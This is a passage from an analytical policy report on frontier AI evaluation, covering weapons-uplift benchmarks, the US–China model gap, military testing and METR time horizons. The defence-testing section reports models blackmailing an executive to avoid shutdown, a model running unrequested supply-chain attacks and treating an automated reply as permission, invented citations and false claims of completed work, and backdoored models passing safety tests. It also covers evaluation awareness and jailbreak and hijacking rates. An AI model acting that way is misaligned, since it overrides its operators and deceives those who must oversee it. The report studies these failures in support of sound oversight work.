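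Another exercise gives some reason to doubt the CB-2 conclusion. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. Anthropic agrees with its partner in the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the plant disease experts kept a small advantage in spotting technical problems. The exercise involved only five teams and a defensive problem, so it cannot establish that a model would replace a leading weapons specialist, but it provides little evidence that a model would not.

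Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of company documents, reports that the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. In June the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same judgment would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording.

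### What DualChem measures

These sources include no public chemistry trial comparable to the one by Hong and colleagues, and officials have mostly had to rely on benchmarks. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, which it developed with the US evaluation centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate. The best reached roughly 67 percent.

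Scale keeps the questions private, so a high score is less likely to come from memorised answers. But accuracy alone cannot measure uplift. A model with 67 percent accuracy would add little if novices could answer 60 percent of the questions correctly with a search engine, but it might add a great deal if they could answer only 10 percent. FedScoop reports no trial with human users, and it describes uplift as help beyond a person's existing knowledge. By that definition a textbook also provides uplift, so officials should check what baseline a claim of uplift uses.

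The errors also matter. If a project depends on five independent answers, each with a 67 percent chance of being right, all five will be right only about 14 percent of the time. A chemist might correct mistakes that a novice might carry forward, so the same model could be far more useful to the chemist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives accuracies of 58.6 to 78.2 percent for several models on an older chemistry benchmark, but accepts that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability".

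DualChem produced clearer evidence about safeguards. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's potential for misuse was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that potential. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. A developer could act on that finding without knowing how much the answers would help a novice.

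### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Developers had already taken precautions before the results of the novice trial appeared. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out serious uplift, according to the summary of its *System card* (2025). In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, also as a precaution. Evidence from human trials was scarce at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one planning trial by Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people, and none by six other developers.

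The case for acting early starts with the harm each possible mistake could do. An unnecessary filter inconveniences researchers until the developer removes it, but a successful biological attack could kill very large numbers of people. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $1 million a year and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguard is then worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability of an attack by more than one in 10,000. Meeting that threshold does not depend on a trial reaching statistical significance, so an 85.5 percent probability of some improvement could be enough to justify a cheap precaution. By the time a trial ends, the model may also be obsolete or, if it is open-weight, impossible to recall.

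Critics can answer that this reasoning bases policy on weak proxies. The same generation of models that outscored virologists on written questions gave novices no measurable advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks. A score might therefore lead to restrictions on vaccine researchers without doing much to stop an attacker. And since no test can prove that a dangerous ability is absent, a rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out uplift may never allow their removal. Anthropic now treats several of its models as having CB-1 capabilities, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Officials can use the label to see which safeguards apply, but it helps little in judging whether the danger has grown from one model to the next.

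Weak proxies can also give false reassurance. If three chemists are too few to justify a burdensome restriction, they are also too few to show that it is unnecessary. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it applied its expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. It also lets vetted life scientists use the model with fewer restrictions, which reduces the harm done if those safeguards prove unnecessary.

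The argument for precaution is convincing for measures like these, which are fairly cheap and which a developer can reverse. It is weaker for a permanent ban on releasing open-weight models or broad limits on biological research, where a mistake would do much more harm and an estimate of uplift would matter more. Governments could get a better estimate by keeping a laboratory, a protocol and a pool of participants ready, so they could test new models within weeks after they are completed. Such a trial should include people with some biological training as well as novices, and should score intermediate steps, since so few people may finish. Hong and colleagues also recommend larger pilot studies, which would give the organisers a realistic completion rate before deciding how many people to recruit.

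## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

Governments also use evaluations to compare countries' models. The US government's AI Action Plan directs the US evaluation centre, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI, to test frontier models from China and publish the results. In May 2026 the centre estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. The same month, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The two estimates compare different groups of models on different tests, so both can be right.

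### What the US centre found

In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

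The differences in security were larger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

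The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro focused on capability and cost. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains and kept the agent software and token budgets the same for every model. One of the benchmarks, PortBench, is a non-public test built by CAISI that requires models to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
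|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 was close to Opus 4.6 in science and ahead of it in mathematics, but well behind in cyber, abstract puzzles and the private software test. The cyber score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

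DeepSeek now compared more favourably on cost. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

### From scores to months

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving each domain equal weight, and puts the capabilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

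DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher, so it should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. To convert points into months, CAISI plots each country's best models by release date and fits a trend line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the American frontier was at the Chinese frontier's current level. If American models improve faster, the same difference in points corresponds to fewer months.

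Three scores from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, show how the choice of method changes the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. The lag is five months if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to exceed Kimi's score. But a straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag almost seven months. Both methods are valid, but the first counts from the day people could use such a model, while the second assumes that capability rose steadily between releases.

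Measurement error matters even more. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom, GPT-5 was already ahead and the lag exceeds eight months. If it is at the top, Kimi was ahead of even GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, and there was no lag. Some of the error probably affects every model in the same direction, so this range of lags exaggerates the uncertainty, but an estimate for a single model should still carry a wide margin of error.

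### One model, several lags

The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and at least three evaluators compared it with earlier closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general and cyber ability, while AISI tested only cyber ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the lag from an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

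| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The longest of these estimates of the gap is twice the shortest, even though they all use the same model and release date. AISI has fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks, so it considers the ranges weaker evidence. A model may also stall on a range because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the cyber skills for the next step.

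CAISI's two reports estimated China's lag at eight months in April and six in June, but they don't establish that the lag shrank. The 16 benchmarks used for DeepSeek included ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which it did badly. None of the 15 used for GLM-5.2 tests abstract reasoning, so some of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests.

The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may be training on public questions or very similar tasks. But the private figure may be too high. Researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores, and some developers of closed models have had access to supposedly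 private questions. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the Chinese models on servers it controlled.

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is for the gap between open and closed models, so it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, and could include open American ones. This currently makes little difference, because *How far behind are open models* finds almost the same lag when it counts only Chinese open models. Which capability is tested makes more difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber alone. AISI's estimate of four to seven months also covers only cyber, and AISI warns against drawing inferences from it about other capabilities.

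Some reports express the gap as a percentage instead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind its American rivals, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure compares DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Since the maximum score is 100, DeepSeek's model also lost 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's. Neither percentage measures the gap in time, and when both models score above 80, there is little room left on the test to measure a better model's lead.

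### What the number can support

Commentators use the gap to argue both for and against export controls on AI chips. Bloomberg Intelligence saw the 3 percent gap as a reason to doubt that the controls work. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could widen to nine months because of tighter rules on rented chips and new obstacles to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It compared this with a Mozilla estimate of three to six months in September, a comparison that is sound only if both figures use the same method.

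Even a reliable measurement of the lag would not show what caused it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months later. A large disadvantage in chips can evidently coexist with a fairly short lag, perhaps because later developers can use better methods or learn from earlier models. Officials who want to know whether export controls work also need evidence about chips, such as the Reuters report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to them.

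The lag of open models behind closed ones is the useful figure for cyber defence, because attackers can run an open model without its safeguards. AISI describes this lag as time in which defenders can prepare. But defenders need to know when open models will match today's closed models, and the estimate measures how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones.

Kimi K3 shows how uncertain the gap is, because the estimate depends on the measure. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, only 100 days before Kimi K3's release, which suggests a gap of about three months. But Kimi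 K3 reached step 17 on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old, and this suggests a gap of about five months. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with the leading models. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while they did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

Defenders also need to know what the trailing model can do in absolute terms. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open model it placed six to seven months behind in cyber, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The American lead does little to help a company that updates its browsers slowly.

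In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the Five Eyes cyber agencies that nobody can now keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious users. If rivals make progress independently, a developer that withholds a model gains at most the time they need to match it. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair important software, and withholding the model may also slow rivals who would have learned from its outputs.

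However, only defenders with access to the model can use it in that time. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and argues that open models may be the only realistic option for most other defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

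The lag also matters to proposals to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. An evaluation cannot answer that question alone, because the answer depends on what officials want the time for. If they wanted to run a safety test that takes three months, for example, they would need to check that the lower end of the estimated lag is at least that long.

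### Hidden models, unequal tests and an interested judge

The best models may be secret, and so missing from these comparisons. The US centre tests some American models before release, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from a public website. A stronger unreleased Chinese model would make the true lag shorter than measured, and a stronger unreleased American model would make it longer. This matters less for estimates of misuse, since criminals mostly use the models available to them. To judge which country will reach a capability first, officials would need intelligence on unreleased models as well as test scores.

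Equal test conditions may also be unfair, because models respond differently to the same set-up. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. To check that it was running the Chinese models properly, CAISI reproduced their developers' scores on question benchmarks, but this provides little evidence that its agent software suited them. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested. Better elicitation might therefore shorten the measured lag, though probably not enough to close a gap as large as DeepSeek V4's on PortBench.

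CAISI turned off the American models' external safeguards for the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, but the public versions have these safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. For an attacker choosing between GLM-5.2 and a public American model, the practical difference may therefore be much smaller than the difference in scores.

The centre's independence is also open to question. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek study as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and the centre has since stopped publishing its assessments. There is still good reason to take its results seriously, since some of them favour Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent and that no publicly available attack hijacked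 GLM-5.2. AISI, which belongs to an allied government but uses its own tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber. Chinese sources have an interest too, in showing a small gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) publicised the 3 percent figure.

Finally, a lead in models may not become a military lead if the leading country adopts its models badly. Qian adds that people often confuse the contest over models with others, such as who generates more electricity or sells more AI products. Still, the gap may matter a great deal for tasks that only one side's models can do, as in the browser test that Kimi K3 failed, and probably much less for work that both countries' models already do well. An armed force would have to test the models on its own work to find out which military tasks belong in which group.

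## Testing models before armed forces and intelligence agencies use them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also want to use these models for work such as sifting intelligence, planning operations and defending networks. An officer who buys a model needs to know how it will behave in daily use, including what it might do without being asked. The usual American defence testing methods suit machines whose behaviour is easier to determine.

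### How defence testing works for ordinary systems

The US Defense Department tests a new system in two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers try it under controlled conditions while they can still change the design. In operational testing, people similar to its eventual users try it in realistic conditions. A master plan sets out what the testers will measure and what they expect to find, which makes it harder to lower the standard once the results are known.

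The department has added principles for AI, including reliability and governability. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) cites the department's definition of a reliable system as one that performs its intended job consistently and avoids "undesirable things". A system is governable if its operators can disengage it or switch it off when it does something they did not intend.

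Testers can check that a system does its job by running it many times, and they can check governability by trying to stop it halfway through a task. Checking that it does nothing undesirable is harder, because someone first has to list the undesirable things it could do. That list is fairly short for a radar, but nobody knows how long it is for a general-purpose model that can write code, send messages and operate other software.

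Ordinary software can fail disastrously too. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, says such incidents led to decades of investment in testing. The resulting methods work reasonably well for conventional software, because engineers can trace its explicit rules and verify what it will do.

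### Why a trained model is harder to test

A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts its numerical parameters, rather than from rules that people write. There may be trillions of these parameters, and engineers cannot tell from them how the model will behave. They have to test it on a sample of situations and hope that the sample resembles those in which it will be used.

CNAS describes an experiment that shows how such a sample can mislead. Researchers trained an AI agent to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agent succeeded every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. Tests on the original courses could not have shown whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

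In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual tests despite having a serious fault, but it is not evidence that commercial models contain one, because Anthropic introduced the fault on purpose.

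Updates also make testing harder. When engineers replace an aircraft component, they can usually focus their new tests on that component and whatever it touches. But further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection to the update's purpose. In the British cyber tests, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one had failed. A safety result for one version is likewise only a guide to how safe the next will be.

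### Misalignment and reliability

A model is misaligned if it pursues an objective other than the one its users intended. CNAS argues that national security agencies should treat misalignment as a problem related to but separate from general unreliability when they buy, test and deploy AI. Greater capability should improve a targeting system that is inaccurate, but it will make one that has learned to look for the wrong targets find more of them. A misaligned system's errors may also compound, because they all serve the same wrong objective, and the system may resist correction.

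CNAS adds that misalignment can stay hidden during development, but so can flaws in other systems. The Patriot's testers, for example, missed its timing error. The other two arguments are better reasons for separate tests because they imply that the usual remedies, a more capable model and a watchful operator, could fail.

Military use may also make misalignment more likely. War creates situations that training did not cover, and the enemy tries to create more of them. Commercial developers have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An army may instead want a model that withholds information from people without clearance, deceives an enemy and supports the use of force, but only when authorized.

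Much of the most alarming evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from contrived experiments. In one by Anthropic, models in a simulated company often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misaligned behaviour has so far been milder in real use. But in a test on conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Even an invented source in an assessment could do real harm to an intelligence agency.

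The Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy takes the other side, accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is reasonable for tasks where a person checks the output and mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker for a model with access to weapons or networks, because nobody can yet measure the risks of imperfect alignment well enough to compare them with the risks of moving too slowly.

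In their memorandum for the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix propose adding tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the operator did not set. In developmental testing, evaluators would look for signs that a model lies, sabotages its task or deliberately underperforms. They would repeat the tests in operational conditions, starting with unclassified information and little access, and return the model to developmental testing if anything worried them. The agency would write down beforehand what results it expected.

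Apollo runs tests of this kind, so it has an interest in agencies requiring them. But Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that they know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model is reliable. They compare their tests to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone.

### When the model recognises the test

Testing a model is less useful if the model behaves well only during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may change how the model behaves. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time on some misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Neither figure includes cases in which a model recognised the test but gave no sign of it.

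When Anthropic then inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that the awareness was affecting its conduct. CNAS also cites September 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo as evidence that awareness tends to rise sharply with more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Developers now rely heavily on it to improve their models.

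Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The exercise did not measure how often models notice tests or behave differently when they do.

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result more than a bad one. Suppose a faulty model would misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks, and testers run it 20 times. If it never recognises a test, it has a 12 percent chance of behaving well in all 20 runs. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves perfectly in those, the chance is 67 percent. Suppose an officer initially thought the model was equally likely to be faulty or entirely sound. After 20 clean runs, the officer could lower the probability of a fault to 11 percent if a faulty model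 would never recognise a test, but only to 40 percent if it would recognise four in five.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A model that misbehaves despite that suspicion may well do the same or worse when it suspects nothing. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it has concluded that the situation isn't real, in which case the test could overstate the danger.

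### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI had to consider that exception when it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It gave the model a cyber evaluation and checked whether it would attack anything outside its assignment. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

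GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install, in 29.2 percent of runs without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits those percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If the runs were also independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time.

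AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

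AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. Astra might have held back because it suspected a test, or gone further because it thought it could do no harm. AISI says it is "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Other models have attacked real targets during tests.

OpenAI ran its own test of whether models overstep their limits, also without the released product's safeguards, and got the opposite ranking.

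| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted targets | 48% | 0% |

OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks in a test based on what it had learned from its models' attack on Hugging Face. Both results can be right. A developer that has studied one failure may have trained its next model to avoid it without removing related failures, though the two scores are not enough to tell whether that happened here. The difference between them does show that a single test is a poor basis for ranking models by how well they keep to their instructions. AISI says past incidents can help evaluators find related failures, but acknowledges that spotting entirely new ones remains an open problem.

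### What an acquisition officer could conclude

Suppose an officer is considering GPT-6 Astra for a unit that looks for weaknesses in the military's own networks. AISI's result shows that written instructions will not reliably keep the model within bounds. The officer could require the unit to run it on an isolated network, monitor it, and have a named person answer its requests for permission. Answering takes little effort and directly addresses the case in which the model mistook an automated message for consent. AISI cautions that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve, so the unit would have to keep testing them.

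The 29 percent rate applies only to AISI's scenarios, so the officer could not conclude that the model would attack outsiders in 29 percent of missions. The result also does not show that Astra generally behaves worse than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. An agency that wants a model to summarise documents should probably give that finding more weight than AISI's, while remembering that OpenAI sells the model.

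The safeguards matter as much as the choice of model. A civilian agency would probably buy the standard product, with the classifiers on. A unit with authority to attack foreign networks might need them off, which would be closer to AISI's set-up. The version also matters. AISI's later range tests of GPT-6.2 Astra did not measure whether it oversteps less often than its predecessor.

If the officer's own trial found no misbehaviour, it would be sensible to give the model limited access and widen it gradually, much as Pistillo and Stix propose. CNAS recommends another exercise, in which a red team plays a misaligned model. The team gets the access the model would have, such as a mailbox or a code repository, and looks for ways to cause harm despite the agency's controls. This tests the controls rather than the model's intentions, so the result does not depend on whether the model recognises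 a test. CNAS also advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so they can use one company's model to check another's.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It covers the use of AI by the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI they adopt, which must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

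The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is less explicit about undesirable behaviour than the Defense Department's older wording. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which presumably includes switching it off. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is the closest of the three to alignment, but the memorandum does not mention misalignment, scheming or evaluation awareness, and it sets no pass mark.

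The memorandum gave the Defense Department, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. They need to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what the tests cover. A separate plan, due within 90 days, was to include an AI test range for national security uses if Congress provided the money. The range could help with evaluation awareness, where models recognise that they are being tested, if it resembled real military systems closely enough, which CNAS also recommends. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress had already required the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before acquiring them.

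Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the language on testing as a departure from earlier guidance, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from caution to speed. The memorandum's text better supports the second view, because it orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and does not require them to finish testing first. The testing language could still have a practical effect, since the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

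The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers directly, because the version in service would remain the version that passed the tests. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt the newest models quickly and close the gap between the models they use and those available to the public. If a proper test takes longer than the interval between releases, an agency will have to choose between an older model it has tested and a better one it has not, and the memorandum gives no rule for making that choice.

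## METR's time horizons: when a measure of progress reaches its limit

An agency that keeps an older model falls behind faster when new models improve quickly. The best-known measure of that pace is a chart from METR, a research non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of METR's money, and AI companies give it free computing credits for testing their models. AI researchers and investors study the chart closely, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It tracks the best models' time horizons, which AISI also measures for its cyber tasks. During 2026 those models became too good for METR's tasks to measure.

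### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The calculation in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with how long people take to do them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

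METR then runs the model on each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Next, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the same form as the one CAISI uses to compare Chinese and American models, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

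Because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of only about four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, k is 1 and the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The model would then succeed on 67 percent of eight-hour tasks and 33 percent of 32-hour tasks, and it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

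A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long a model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate at a given horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it consistently fails. METR compares its human timings to the work of a new hire or freelancer, since a professional who already knew the project would often need less time.

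### The trend and a worked example

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

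METR (2026) published the figures for the first four models in January, before it corrected an error in its statistical method. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give almost the same doubling time for that period, 196 days, but a shorter one for more recent models: 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent although the model had not changed.

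Suppose a planner wants to know when models will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. Getting there from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would take 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)). The table also includes a doubling time of four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested might be the pace since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 167 hours reached |
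|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |

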